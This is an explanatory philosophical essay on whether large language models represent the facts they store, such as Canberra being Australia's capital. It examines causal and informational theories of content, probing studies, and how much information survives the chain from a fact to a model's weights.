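# Whether Language Models Represent the Facts They Store

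## The question and the terms needed to ask it

A large language model is a computer program that writes text by repeatedly predicting the next word. These programs answer factual questions, often without looking anything up. When asked for the capital of Australia, a current model will almost always reply "Canberra". Something inside the program must account for the right answer, and philosophers and AI researchers disagree about how to describe it. Some hold that the model represents the fact that Canberra is the capital, roughly as a person's memory does, while others hold that it stores only statistics about words.

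Canberra is a useful example because Sydney, which is bigger and more famous, appears near "Australia" far more often. A program that simply returned the city mentioned most often with "Australia" would get the capital wrong. Older models made many mistakes of this sort. Kang and Choi (2023), in *Impact of Co-occurrence on Factual Knowledge of Large Language Models*, counted which words appeared in the same documents across the Pile, the 800-gigabyte text collection used to train GPT-J. In 38 percent of GPT-J's errors, the wrong answer appeared with the subject of the question more often than the right one did. For example, GPT-J named Google as the owner of Bell Labs instead of Nokia. When Kang and Choi limited the options to answers of the right type, always choosing the one that appeared most often with the subject got about 60 percent of the facts right, which was as good as GPT-J.

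A model that says "Canberra" must be using something more specific than that, but it could still be using a statistic, because "Canberra" is the word that usually follows "the capital of Australia is". The example therefore rules out only the crudest version of the statistical view.

We also have to explain more than how a model produces one word. The model Llama 3.3-70B wrote LLMpedia's encyclopedia article *Canberra* without access to any documents. It placed the city about 290 kilometres southwest of Sydney and 660 northeast of Melbourne, and the true distances are 285 and 669. Another LLMpedia article, by DeepSeek V3.2, gives the correct latitude to the second of arc and the correct founding date, 12 March 1913.

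### How a language model works

A model takes in text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It converts each token into a vector, a long list of numbers, and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. In each layer, an attention part lets a token's vector take in information from earlier tokens, so the vector at the end of "The capital of Australia is" can depend on "Australia". A feed-forward part, also called a multi-layer perceptron or MLP, then transforms each vector separately. The model uses the last vector in the top layer to compute a probability for every token that could come next. The program picks one of the likelier tokens, adds it to the text and repeats the process.

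Training sets the numbers that govern all this. In the first stage, pretraining, the model predicts the next token in an existing text. An algorithm compares the prediction with the actual next token and adjusts the numbers slightly to make that token more probable. This process repeats over an enormous body of writing. In the second stage, post-training, people or automated systems rate the model's answers, and developers adjust the numbers again to make highly rated answers more likely.

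Training first rewards plausible continuations and then answers that people like. It doesn't directly reward truth, as Goldstein and Levinstein (2024) note in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*. OpenAI's *Why Language Models Hallucinate* shows that the training objectives would lead to some errors even if every training text were free of them. But a system whose goal is prediction may still track the truth as a means to that goal, as Herrmann and Levinstein (2024) point out in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*.

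A model's weights are the numbers that training fixes. They stay the same whatever anyone types, and they hold the model's lasting knowledge. Activations are the temporary numbers that the model computes while it processes a particular text. Anything the model has stored about Canberra is in the weights even when nobody asks about it, and it has to affect the activations when somebody does. Goldstein and Levinstein look for representations in the activations.

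Activations can show that a model which answers correctly gave a wrong answer the higher probability in earlier layers. *Signatures of human-like processing in Transformer forward passes* (Hu, Lepori and Franke, 2025) tested 18 models on sentences such as "The capital of Illinois is", using 42 countries and US states whose biggest city is not the capital. The study converted the activations at each layer into next-token probabilities, as though the model had to answer at that point, and compared the capital (Springfield) with the biggest city (Chicago). In GPT-2, the smallest model, the biggest city had the higher probability at every layer. In OLMo-2 13B, a mid-sized model, the biggest city led in the middle layers and the capital overtook it later. In Llama-3.1 405B, the largest, the capital led throughout.

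### Vehicle and content

A representation here is an internal state that stands for something else and can be accurate or inaccurate about it. Engineers use the word more loosely, for any internal encoding of data that a model can operate on. Landau and Keren (2026), in *The Concept of Representation in ML*, accept the loose use but object when people move from it to claims about what models represent in the stricter sense, which requires more than a correlation between an internal state and something outside the model.

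Philosophers distinguish a representation's vehicle from its content. The vehicle is the physical or computational state that does the representing, and the content is what it represents. On a paper map, the vehicle is the ink and the content is the layout of the land. In a language model, the vehicle might be a pattern of activations, and the content might be that Canberra is the capital of Australia.

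Interpretability researchers, who study the inner workings of trained networks, tend to use the word "feature" both for things inside a network and for properties of its input. The philosopher Iwan Williams collected examples in the essay *What the hell is a representation, anyway?* A 2020 paper by Olah and colleagues on image-recognition networks describes features as connected by weights, which puts them inside the network. Elsewhere the same paper describes the network as looking for features such as a cat's eyes and whiskers, which are in the picture. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage and colleagues, 2022) mostly uses the word for properties of the input, but it also calls a curve detector a feature, and a curve detector is part of the network. The confusion has lasted. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) defines a feature as one kind of vehicle, a geometric structure in the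 space of possible activations. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) lists three kinds of vehicle among the word's possible meanings: single neurons, directions in that space and nodes in circuits.

Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*, stress that what contents a model represents is a separate question from which vehicles, such as activations, carry them. A researcher could find the activations that switch the answer from "Canberra" to "Sydney" and still not know whether they stand for a city, a word or something else.

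Contents also differ in kind. A state might stand for an object, such as Canberra, a relation, such as being the capital of something, or a whole proposition, such as that Canberra is the capital of Australia. Only a proposition can be true or false, so representing a fact takes more than representing the things it involves. Williams and colleagues list as an open question how models build propositions out of such parts, if they do.

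### Original and derived content

A road sign with "Canberra" on it is about Canberra because people read it that way. Philosophers call being about something "intentionality", for which Speaks (2007), in *Intentionality*, gives "aboutness" as the nearest synonym. The sign's content is derived, which means that the sign has it only because people interpret it. A state has original content if it has that content by itself. Thoughts are the standard example, since a person's memory of Canberra is about Canberra without anyone interpreting it. Adams and Aizawa (2006), in *Defending Non-Derived Content*, defend original content against the philosopher Daniel Dennett, whom they read as claiming both that humans have only derived content and that there is no distinction between original and derived content.

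A model's output has derived content simply because readers can interpret it. Any English speaker who sees "Canberra" on a screen will take it to name a city, even if a random letter generator produced it. The dispute is about whether any state inside the model has original content.

In *The Vector Grounding Problem* (2023), Coelho Mollo and Millière use the terms "intrinsic" and "extrinsic" meaning, and trace the difficulty to a thought experiment by the cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad. Someone who knows no language tries to learn Chinese from a Chinese–Chinese dictionary. Every string of characters leads only to more strings, never to the things the characters name. A language model's vectors are less arbitrary than the shapes in the dictionary, because patterns of real usage have shaped them, but a text-only model also has only text to learn from. Many newer models learn from images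 as well, but Coelho Mollo and Millière argue that this is neither necessary nor sufficient for a connection to the world.

### True sentences, understanding and consciousness

Producing a true sentence is weak evidence that a language model represents the fact. *Label-Free Reinforcement Learning via Cross-Model Entropy* (2026) reproduces an answer in which a very small model, with half a billion weights, correctly names Canberra as Australia's capital. The model then calls Canberra the country's largest city, puts it on the northern coast and gives it more than three million people. Canberra is inland and has fewer than half a million people. These errors suggest that the model was repeating a stock phrase when it named the capital, but they don't prove that it lacks the fact, since a child can know a country's capital without being able to find it on a map.

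A false sentence is also weak evidence that a fact is missing. *Thinking Fast and Slow in Large Language Models* (2022) asked people and models trick questions, including "What country is Sydney the capital of?" Someone who blurts out "Australia" may know that the capital is Canberra. Accuracy therefore has to apply to internal states as well as to words.

Representing a fact also requires less than understanding it or being conscious. Coelho Mollo and Millière do not claim that language models understand anything or have mental lives. They think states that connect to the world may be a step towards understanding but are probably not enough for it. A model could therefore represent that Canberra is the capital of Australia without being conscious. Anyone who thinks representation requires consciousness will reject this, but they need a separate argument for that view.

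### A pupil, a database row and a thermostat

Suppose a person learned at school that Canberra is the capital of Australia and has never been there. Hardly anyone doubts that this person's memory represents the fact, though all of it came from a teacher or a book. Rhee (2026), in *Beyond Hooking Onto the World*, makes the general point with Napoleon, electrons and black holes, which people can refer to without having perceived them. So learning from words alone cannot disqualify a model. The two cases still differ, because the person has lived in a town and seen a map, and can connect the word "city" to things they have experienced. Rhee concludes that models could have at most a derivative form of reference, inherited through human language.

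A row in a database might have "Australia" in the column for countries and "Canberra" in the column for capitals. Such a row can be wrong. A commonsense database at the Max Planck Institute for Informatics has an entry that lists Sydney as the capital of Australia. But the row seems to be wrong only because the database's designers and users treat the column as a list of capitals, which makes the row's content derived. *Language Models as Knowledge Bases?* (Petroni et al., 2019) tested early language models as substitutes for such databases and found that one of them, BERT-large, was competitive with more conventional methods at recalling facts. If a model is just a database with an unusual method of storage, its facts have derived content too.

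The simplest case is the thermostat, whose internal state varies with the temperature of the room and switches the heating on or off. In *Ascribing Mental Qualities to Machines*, the computer scientist John McCarthy (1979) credited thermostats with beliefs. He held that such talk is legitimate when it expresses the same information about a machine as it does about a person, and useful when it helps people to predict or repair the machine. On this approach, a book might have a "passive form of knowledge". Many readers will find this too generous. Yet unlike the database row, the thermostat has direct contact with what its state is meant to represent, and its behaviour depends on that state, though only through one switch. A language model has no direct contact with Australia, but its stored facts may have many uses. How much each difference matters depends on causal theories and functional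 criteria of representation.

### Text, opinion or the world

Suppose that some state in a model does represent something when the model answers "Canberra". There are three candidates for what it represents.

- *Patterns in text.* The state stands for a regularity in writing, such as that "Canberra" tends to follow "the capital of Australia is". It is accurate if the regularity holds.
- *What people say or believe.* The state stands for the opinion that Canberra is the capital. It is accurate if people hold that opinion, whether or not the opinion is true.
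- *The world.* The state stands for Canberra's being the capital of Australia. It is accurate only if Canberra is the capital.

States about the world, general opinion and text are usually all accurate together, so we cannot tell them apart from the model's answer alone. But a change in the world can make some of them inaccurate before others. If Australia secretly moved its capital from Canberra back to Melbourne, where Parliament sat until 1927, a state about the world would at first be inaccurate, while a state about general opinion or text would still be accurate. A month after the move was announced, everyone would believe that Melbourne was the capital, but the past century's writing would still overwhelmingly favour "Canberra". Only a state about patterns in that writing would then be accurate.

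Experiments run into the same difficulty. Researchers often study stored facts with a probe, a small classifier trained to predict some property from a model's activations. Marks and Tegmark (2023), in *The Geometry of Truth*, warn that a probe for truth may have found some other property that correlates with truth in its training examples. *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models* (2025) describes the "truth" that earlier studies found in models as agreement with the majority of examples in the training data. That description fits a model that represents what texts say or what people believe at least as well as it fits one that represents the world.

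Whether language models represent the facts they store is disputed because, as Williams (2025) explains in *Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?*, many models receive and produce only text, yet their internal states correspond systematically to places, dates and colours. The answer matters to anyone interpreting those states. For example, a lie detector might compare a model's internal states with its output. If the state it reads tracks popular opinion, the detector will fail to flag a popular falsehood.

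## Causal theories of what a state is about

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Theories of Mental Content* introduces causal theories with a photograph of an identical twin. The photo looks equally like Judy and her twin Trudy, but it is a photo of Judy because she stood in front of the camera. It would still be a photo of Judy if it came out looking nothing like her. Many philosophers think thoughts get their content in a similar way, from a causal connection to things rather than a likeness to them. If they are right, whether a model represents that Canberra is the capital of Australia depends partly on how its internal states came about.

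Three theories use causal chains to explain different things. Saul Kripke and Hilary Putnam explained how a word comes to refer to one thing and not another. Fred Dretske and Jerry Fodor tried to explain how a mental state gets its content. C. B. Martin and Max Deutscher explained how remembering an event differs from merely having an accurate idea of it. A state can meet the conditions of one theory and fail those of the others, so saying that a model has or lacks "a causal link" to Canberra settles little.

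### Names and the people who pass them on

In *Naming and Necessity*, Kripke argued against the view that a name refers to whatever fits the description a speaker has in mind. Most people who have heard of Kurt Gödel know only that he proved the incompleteness of arithmetic. Kripke imagined that a man called Schmidt had really found the proof and Gödel had got hold of the manuscript. On the description view, these people would be talking about Schmidt when they say "Gödel". Kripke thought this was plainly wrong, because they would be talking about Gödel and have a false belief about him.

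A chain of speakers connects them to Gödel. Someone who has heard of Richard Feynman in the marketplace but couldn't tell him from any other famous physicist still refers to Feynman when using his name, even if they don't remember where the name came from. Kripke's rough statement of the theory has three conditions.

1. Someone gives a thing its name in an initial "baptism", by pointing at the thing or by describing it.
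2. The name passes from speaker to speaker, from the baptism to the present use.
3. Each person who picks up the name intends to use it for the same thing as the person they heard it from.

A man who hears "Napoleon" and decides to give the name to his pet aardvark fails the third condition. The aardvark's name has a historical connection to the emperor, but not the right kind. In *Kripke's theory of reference*, Sider calls two uses of a name "properly linked" only if the later speaker has the required intention. Kripke doubted that this intention was enough. If a teacher invents a story about a man who squared the circle and happens to use the name of a neighbour, George Smith, it isn't clear that the pupils acquire a false belief about the neighbour. For such reasons, Kripke offered a "better picture" rather than a finished theory.

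Putnam, in *The Meaning of "Meaning"*, extended the point to words for kinds of thing. He imagined a planet, Twin Earth, exactly like Earth except that the liquid in its lakes is not H₂O but a different compound, XYZ, which looks and tastes the same. In 1750 no chemist on either planet could have told the two apart. An Earth speaker and a Twin Earth duplicate could have had the same thoughts and feelings, yet "water" referred to H₂O for one and to XYZ for the other. Putnam also said that he couldn't tell an elm from a beech, but his word "elm" still referred to elms because other people in his community could recognise them. He called this the division of linguistic labour. According to Hacking, Putnam later rejected the label "causal theory of reference" and preferred "historical" or "collective".

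If Putnam's lesson applies to machines, nobody could discover what a model's states are about by examining the model alone. Two networks trained on identical text, one on each planet, would have the same weights and the same activations when processing the word "water".

Canberra was baptised almost literally in 1913, when Lady Denman, the wife of the governor-general, announced the new city's name at its founding ceremony. Pupils who learn the name from a teacher refer to that city even if they think it lies on the coast. So the very small model's mistake of putting Canberra on the northern coast does not show that its word "Canberra" fails to refer. It is harder to say whether a model belongs to the chain at all, because the third condition requires an intention.

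Because of that condition, the theory assumes that speakers can already intend to refer to things, as Kripke acknowledged. It therefore cannot explain how a state could get content before any other state had it. The theory also covers only the parts of a fact that have names. It explains how "Canberra" refers to a city, but not how a state comes to represent the fact that the city is the capital.

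### Information needs alternatives

Dretske's theory deals with whole facts from the start. It begins with natural signs, such as the rings of a tree, which indicate its age whether or not anyone counts them. Jaeger (2004) gives the definition from Dretske's 1981 book *Knowledge and the Flow of Information*. Let k be what the receiver already knows. A signal r carries the information that s is F if and only if:

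1. P(s is F | r, k) = 1, and
2. P(s is F | k) < 1.

A signal carries the information that something is so only if it makes that fact certain, with a probability of 1, and the fact was not certain without it. Dretske (1983), in *Knowledge and the flow of information*, described knowledge as belief produced by information. Suppes, in *Probability and information*, objected that requiring a probability of 1 was a mistake. The requirement is hard to meet. If one atlas in a million misprints the entry for Australia, then strictly no atlas carries the information that Canberra is the capital, unless the reader can rule the misprint out.

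A more forgiving measure comes from the mathematical theory of communication. Let X be the fact in question and Y the internal state that may carry information about it. The entropy H(X) = −Σ p(x) log₂ p(x) gives the uncertainty about X in bits, where p(x) is the probability of each value x that X can take. H(X|Y) is the average uncertainty that remains for someone who knows Y. The mutual information between the two is the difference:

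I(X;Y) = H(X) − H(X|Y)

Suppose someone draws one of eight countries at random, each with a different capital. Before anyone looks at Y, the uncertainty about the capital is 3 bits. If Y always identifies the capital, no uncertainty remains, so the mutual information is 3 bits. If Y only narrows the choice to two equally likely cities, 1 bit of uncertainty remains, so the mutual information is 2 bits.

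Now let X be the capital of Australia alone. X is Canberra with probability 1, so H(X) is 0. H(X|Y) can never exceed H(X), so I(X;Y) is also 0 for any Y. On this measure, no brain, book or computer carries any information about a single unchanging fact. Dretske's second condition reflects the same point, which he took from Claude Shannon's mathematics. According to the summary in Information Philosopher's *Fred Dretske*, a message transmits nothing unless there were alternatives to it.

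The alternatives can come from other countries, as in the draw above. This is convenient for experiments, but a country's name already determines its capital. A state that only copied the word "Australia" from the question would therefore have the full 3 bits of mutual information with the capital, even though someone who didn't know the answer couldn't get the word "Canberra" from it.

The alternatives can also be ways history might have gone. Australia's parliament chose Dalgety as the site of the capital in 1904 and switched to the Canberra district in 1908. If it had kept Dalgety, atlases would name a different capital, and a person who learned from them would be in a different state. On this version of the measure, a copy of the word "Australia" carries no information about the capital, because the question would have been the same in both histories. This fits the ordinary idea of storing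 a fact much better. But someone must decide which histories count and how probable each one was, and observed frequencies cannot settle either matter. Training a second model on text with Dalgety in place of Canberra would show only that the state varies with the text.

Even with suitable alternatives, mutual information is a poor definition of representation. It is symmetric, so the capital carries as much information about the model's state as the state does about the capital, yet Canberra does not represent any part of a language model. Mutual information is also very common. Landau and Keren cite a proof that the number of possible accidental correlations between activations and outside properties grows with model size, so a large network will correlate with many things it has no use for.

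### The cow at night

The best-known objection is that causal theories can't account for error. Suppose a brain state occurs when a person sees a horse, and one night a cow outside the window causes it. Most people would say that the person has mistaken a cow for a horse. But if a state is about whatever reliably causes it, and cows at night reliably cause this one, then it is about horses-or-cows-at-night. The cow is one of those, so the person has made no mistake. Fodor called this the disjunction problem, because it always seems possible to replace a simple content, such as "horse", with one that contains an "or".

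*Misrepresentation as a Barrier for Interp (Part I)*, a dialogue for researchers who study the insides of neural networks, makes the same point about mutual information. If a network's "horse" pattern sometimes becomes active for cows, the correlations alone don't show whether the pattern has a second meaning or is wrong. Stored facts raise the same difficulty. Hu and colleagues found that GPT-2 favours a place's biggest city over its capital. If some state in the model causes this, one could describe it as a mistaken state about capitals or as an accurate state about cities that are either capitals or very large.

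Two earlier theories had restricted which causes count, and Fodor criticised both when he set out the problem in 1984. Dennis Stampe, who started the modern debate in 1977, counted only causes in favourable conditions, in which only horses would set off the state. Fodor answered that the state might then mean "horse in good light", and that nothing guarantees it keeps the same meaning in the dark. Dretske proposed in 1981 that a learning period settles the content. A teacher corrects the learner until the state responds to horses, and if anything else sets it off afterwards, that is an error. Fodor objected that learning has no clear end, and that a cow shown on the last night of the lessons would also have set off the state, so the learner may just as well have learned "horse or cow at night". Ruling this out requires mentioning what the teacher meant to teach, which already assumes the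 notion of content that the theory is meant to explain.

The objection about where learning ends is weaker for a language model, since developers stop training at a definite moment and the weights then stay fixed. The other objection still applies. Suppose that, on the last day of training, a model would have answered "Sydney" to an unusual question about Australia's capital. Then there is no more reason to say it learned "capital" than to say it learned "capital, or famous city in unusual questions". Later work on this idea relies on what a state was selected to do, and belongs with the discussion of the choice between text, opinion and the world.

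A comment beneath the dialogue suggests that the error lies in the predictions the observer goes on to make. If the observer confidently expects to see a horse when someone shines a torch on the animal, the state was wrong. If the observer expects a horse or a cow with equal probability, the state meant "horse or cow". This is plausible, but the expectation of seeing a horse also has content that needs explaining.

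### Fodor's asymmetric dependence

Fodor's own solution was to rank the causes. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy states his theory as follows, with "X" for the internal state and X for the kind of thing it is about. "X" means X if:

1. it is a law that Xs cause "X"s;
2. whenever anything else causes "X"s, it does so only because Xs do, and not the other way round;
3. this dependence holds at one and the same time, and is not a matter of which cause came first.

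Cows seen at night trigger the horse state only because horses trigger it and the cows look like horses. If horses stopped triggering it, cows would too, but if better street lighting ended the confusion, horses would still trigger it. The state therefore means horse. The third condition deals with cases such as Pavlov's dogs, in which a bell came to cause salivation only because food already did. The bell's effect depends on food's effect only in the order of learning, and that doesn't make salivation a thought about food.

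The standard objection is that nobody has explained what would make the dependence hold. In the brain, "X" is some pattern of chemical events, and many things should be able to produce that pattern whether or not horses do. A defender of the theory can't reply that cows produce it only because it means horse and people confuse cows with horses. That reply would be circular, since the theory is meant to explain meaning in terms of dependence. Fred Adams and Kenneth Aizawa pointed out in 1994 that a microelectrode could set off the pattern directly, which violates the second condition.

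Researchers who study language models routinely use an equivalent of the microelectrode. They can add a vector to a model's activations and turn on a state whatever the text is about. Since they can do this to almost any state, almost no state would meet the second condition. A defender of the theory could count only causes that arrive through the model's ordinary input, but that would reintroduce Stampe's favourable conditions.

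Fodor's theory has a separate difficulty with states about individual things, such as Canberra. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Causal Theories of Mental Content* distinguish Stampe, who linked individual things to mental states, from Fodor, who linked properties by laws. Laws of nature cover kinds, such as horses, rather than particular cities, so Fodor's conditions might apply to a state for "capital" but not directly to a state for Canberra.

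In a comment on the blog post *Was Psychosemantics a Failure?*, the philosopher Frances Egan doubts that any existing informational or functional theory picks out content as precise as mental representation requires. Her example is that whatever links a mental state to cows also links it to undetached parts of cows. This problem affects theories of human thought as much as those of machines, so it gives no reason to deny content to a model while allowing it to a person.

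### Which link in the chain

A horse causes the thought of a horse through light, an image on the retina and a series of nerve signals. All of these also reliably cause the thought. The distance problem for a causal theory is to explain why the thought is about the horse and not about the retinal image.

Asymmetric dependence tends to give the wrong answer here. Fodor imagined a case in which dogs could cause the "dog" state only through one kind of visual image. If that image stopped causing the state, dogs would stop causing it too. But if dogs changed their appearance, the image would still cause the state while dogs no longer did. The link with dogs therefore depends on the link with the image, but not the reverse, so by Fodor's conditions the state means the image. In reality, dogs cause the state through many sights and sounds, and any one of these routes could fail without affecting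 the rest. There may then be no basic link on which the others depend, in which case the state would mean nothing under Fodor's conditions.

On Robert Rupert's Best Test Theory of 1999, a state that represents a natural kind, such as a species or chemical substance, is about the kind whose members trigger it most often relative to how often the person meets them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that a child in a city may think of pigs every time someone asks what animal goes "oink, oink", but much less reliably on meeting an actual pig. The theory would then have the awkward result that the child's "pig" state means the question. In a model that takes in only text, only questions and other sentences directly trigger a state, so a theory of this sort will tend to make text the content of the model's states.

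The same problem arises for the pupil, who knows Canberra only through a teacher or a book. If the pupil's memory is still about the city, some principle must allow a state to be about a distant cause rather than a nearer one. Anyone who denies that this principle applies to a model has to identify a difference between the model and the pupil other than how indirectly they learned about the city.

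### Remembering through a trace

Martin and Deutscher's theory, from their 1966 paper "Remembering", concerns the route by which the past reaches the present. Langland-Hassan, in *Propping up the Causal Theory*, sets out their conditions for a person's remembering an event:

1. the person represents the event with reasonable accuracy;
2. the person observed the event;
3. the experience of it helped to produce a state, or a succession of states, in the person, which finally produced the representation;
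4. the experience helped to produce the very state that is at work when something prompts the person to remember;
5. that state is a "structural analogue" of the thing remembered.

Martin and Deutscher numbered the fourth and fifth conditions as additions to the third. They added the fourth because of a case in which a man called Kent has an accident and describes it to his friend Gray. A second accident wipes out Kent's memory of the first. Gray then tells him about the first accident, and Kent later forgets being told. Kent now has an accurate idea of the first accident, and the accident caused that idea, but only through what Gray told him. He has relearned what happened and doesn't remember it. Most philosophers have since dropped the fifth condition as too specific and require only that the state be a memory trace.

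Taken literally, this theory implies that people don't remember that Canberra is the capital, because they never saw it become the capital. At most they remember the lesson in which they heard about it, and many have forgotten the lesson but still know the fact. The theory is mainly about events, but it is easy to adapt to facts. A person recalls a fact if the present answer comes from an earlier occasion of learning it, through a trace that has stayed in the person ever since. On this version, a language model that finds "Canberra" in a search result and repeats it is in the same position as Kent after his talk with Gray, and only a model that answers from its weights can be recalling the fact.

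Langland-Hassan describes a newer objection. Many memory researchers now think that a single trace is shaped by many experiences, as a pattern of connection strengths in a network would be. Such a trace cannot by itself determine which birthday party someone is remembering. This is a serious problem for memories of events but matters much less for facts, because a hundred encounters with the sentence "Canberra is Australia's capital" all have the same content, and someone can give the answer without having a particular encounter in mind.

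### The pupil, the database row and the thermostat

The three cases from the opening of the subject come out differently under each theory.

| | Reference of a name | Carrying information | Lawful cause (Fodor) | Remembering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Pupil** | "Canberra" refers to the city, by way of the teacher | Yes, if the teacher or book was reliable enough | No law for a single city; perhaps one for capitals | The lesson, but not the choice of the capital |
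| **Database row** | "Canberra" refers by way of the person who typed it | Yes, if a different capital would have led to a different entry | Doubtful, since people can type anything for any reason | No, because the row has had no experiences |
| **Thermostat** | There is no name | Yes, about the room and also about its own metal strip | Yes, but the strip's own temperature is the nearer cause | No, because it keeps no trace |

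The thermostat's only strength is its almost perfect connection to the temperature, and connection is where the pupil is weakest. For the row's entry, the connection depends on whether we are asking about the word or the fact. Suppose a clerk fills the column for capitals by drawing the names of Australian cities from a hat, and happens to draw Canberra. The clerk uses the name as everyone else does, so it refers to Canberra, and the entry is true. But the entry would have been the same whatever the capital was, so it carries no information about which city is the capital and is worthless as evidence, even though it is about the right city.

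In ordinary software, then, the designer's intention determines what an entry is supposed to be about, and the causal link determines whether anyone should trust it. If someone enters "Sydney" for Australia in a column headed "capital", the entry is wrong. If the heading were "largest city", the same entry, typed by the same person from the same source, would be right. Similarly, the height of the mercury in a thermometer depends on both temperature and air pressure, so one could also use it as a pressure gauge, and which of the two it measures depends on what it is for. Dretske accepted something similar for the thermostat, whose metal strip got its function because a manufacturer installed it for what it indicates.

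A designer's intentions can't explain what a state in a language model is about. Developers choose the training text and method, but nobody designs a particular state to stand for Canberra in the way that someone designs a database column for capitals. If such a state has any content, that content must come from its causal link to Canberra, the training process or what the model does with the state.

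### Facts that cause nothing

People and models can evidently store information about things that have no effects, such as Santa Claus. Kripke allowed that a chain may lead from children's use of the name to a historical saint, but thought that the children probably don't refer to the saint, perhaps because someone along the way failed to keep the reference fixed. Informational theories of content then have no Santa at the end of the chain for a state to carry information about. A commenter on *Misrepresentation as a Barrier for Interp (Part I)* replies that somebody who thinks Santa is green and furry and hates fun has still made a mistake, since beliefs about Santa carry information about what the culture says of him. This explains the mistake well, but it makes the content a matter of what people say. A model's states about Santa's home and Australia's capital presumably came from its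 training in much the same way, so a defender of content about the world has to explain why only the state about the capital is about more than what people say.

Fodor could appeal to laws, since there might be a law about how unicorns would affect people even though no unicorns exist. This fails for individuals that don't exist, such as Vulcan, a planet that astronomers once believed in. Another option is to build the content from parts. A thought of a unicorn might combine representations of a horse, a horn and a relation between them, each with its own causal history.

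Numbers have no effects, so causal theories have trouble explaining how a state can be about them. The sum 7 + 5 = 12 is necessarily true, so its probability is 1 before any signal arrives, and by Dretske's second condition no signal can carry the information that it is true. Causal theorists usually concede the point and present their conditions as sufficient for content but not necessary. Words like "plus" might then get their meaning from their connections with other words. If some contents don't need a causal link, the lack of one doesn't prove that a state has no content.

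Theories based on information handle future facts more easily than theories based on causation. A total eclipse of the sun will cross Sydney on 22 July 2028. The eclipse can't have caused anyone's present beliefs about it, because a cause can't come after its effect. But the present motions of the moon and the earth lead to both the eclipse and the astronomers' tables, so the tables carry information about the eclipse even though the eclipse didn't cause them. Kripke's theory also allows for future events, because a baptism can use a description, so someone can name an eclipse before it happens.

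### A flower that follows a hidden sun

All these theories treat a broken connection as a problem to overcome, but the philosopher Brian Cantwell Smith, in *On the Origin of Objects*, thought representation begins when the connection breaks. *The middle distance* (Keer, 2019) collects his examples. In the popular story, an ordinary sunflower turns with the sun and stops when the sun goes behind a tree. Smith imagined a super-sunflower that keeps turning at about a quarter of a degree per minute while the sun is hidden, so that it faces roughly the right way when the light returns.

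While the sun is hidden, its position has no effect on the flower, so on a theory that requires a present cause, the flower's direction is no longer about the sun. The direction still carries information about the sun's position, provided that the sun keeps to its usual course, and it derives from earlier contact with the sun, much as a memory does. Most importantly, it can now be wrong. If the sun stopped behind the tree, the flower would turn past it. The ordinary sunflower and the thermostat can hardly make such an error, because their states depend so closely on their present causes.

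In Smith's examples from computing, engineers deliberately break the causal connection between a state and what it is about. One example is a check code, a short number sent with a 32-bit word to record how many of its bits are ones. If a cosmic ray flips a bit in the word, the code must stay the same, because a code that always changed with the word could never reveal a fault. Another is a file cache, which keeps a copy of data so that a computer doesn't have to go back to the original. Because the cache isn't checked against the original each time, it can go out of date.

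Smith thought all these cases were still too simple to have genuine content. But they do show that a fact's present influence on a state is the wrong test for a memory. The weights of a language model resemble the cache more than the flower. They don't change with the world after training ends, so whatever they hold about Australia's capital will stay the same if the capital moves.

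## The causal chain from a fact to a model's weights

A language model that answers from its weights has had no contact with Canberra except through text, yet an unbroken causal route leads from the city to the answer. When the Australian parliament chose the Canberra district in 1908, legislators, clerks and reporters saw it happen. They wrote laws and newspaper articles. Later writers, who had seen none of it, drew on these for atlases, textbooks and web pages, and developers gathered copies of many such pages into a training set. During pretraining, when a program reached "The capital of Australia is" on one of these pages, it adjusted each weight w:

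w ← w − η · ∂L/∂w, where L = −log p("Canberra" | the preceding text)

The loss L is high when the model gives "Canberra" a low probability. The derivative measures how a change in w would affect the loss. The program moves w in the direction that lowers the loss, by an amount that depends on the learning rate η. Months later, when someone asks for the capital of Australia, the weights produce activations that give "Canberra" a high probability.

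The fact affects this calculation only through the word on the page. If parliament had kept Dalgety, that word would have been "Dalgety", and the same rule would have made it more probable.

A pupil who knows the capital only from a textbook depends on a very similar chain.

| Link | Pupil with a textbook | Language model |
|---|---|---|
| Fact to observers | People see parliament choose the district | The same |
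| Observers to documents | Their reports reach the textbook's author | Their reports reach the authors of many pages |
| Documents to learner | The pupil reads a sentence, already knowing what a city is | A program turns sentences into tokens and vectors |
| Learner to store | The pupil's brain changes, sometimes after one reading | The weights change slightly, usually over many passages |
| Store to answer | The pupil remembers and speaks | The weights shape the activations, and the program picks a likely token |

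The causal chains for a pupil and a model differ only in how the learner takes in the text. A pupil may trust a textbook more than a joke. A model is trained on both with the same update rule, although the surrounding text may help it tell them apart.

In *A Categorical Analysis of Large Language Models*, Floridi, Jia and Tohmé (2025) diagram the human and machine routes. Only the human route has an arrow directly to the world, which represents experience, though people can also consult written content. Floridi and colleagues conclude that models "circumvent" the problem of connecting symbols to the world, rather than solve it, by using content that people have already connected. But the pupil also relies on other people's connection for the name "Canberra", and the pupil's own experience helps only with general words such as "city".

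### How much information survives

A causal chain can exist and still carry little information. Take a yes-or-no fact that could equally well have gone either way, and five documents that each report it correctly with probability 0.8. If their errors are independent, the probability that at least three are right is:

10(0.8³)(0.2²) + 5(0.8⁴)(0.2) + 0.8⁵ ≈ 0.205 + 0.410 + 0.328 ≈ 0.942

A learner that stores the majority answer is therefore right about 94 percent of the time. The remaining uncertainty is H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1−p) log₂(1−p), which is about 0.32 bits for p = 0.942. The uncertainty was initially 1 bit, so the stored answer carries about 0.68 bits of information about the fact.

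Now suppose that four of the documents are copies of the fifth. All five are then right or wrong together, so the majority is right with probability 0.8 and carries only about 0.28 bits. The result is the same if only three of the five are copies of one another, because those three always decide the majority.

Copying also makes agreement misleading. If five independent documents agree, the odds that they are right are 0.8⁵ to 0.2⁵, or 1,024 to 1, but for five copies of one document the odds are still 4 to 1. A learner that counts documents will be equally confident in both cases.

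Training text contains a lot of copying. Developers can remove exact duplicates fairly easily, but a hundred web pages that paraphrase one encyclopedia entry look like a hundred independent sources. This hardly matters for facts about Canberra that almost every source gets right, but it does matter for the birthplace of a minor politician, where every page may repeat one early mistake. A pupil with a single textbook that is right 99 percent of the time would have about 0.92 bits of information, more than the model gets from five independent but less reliable documents.

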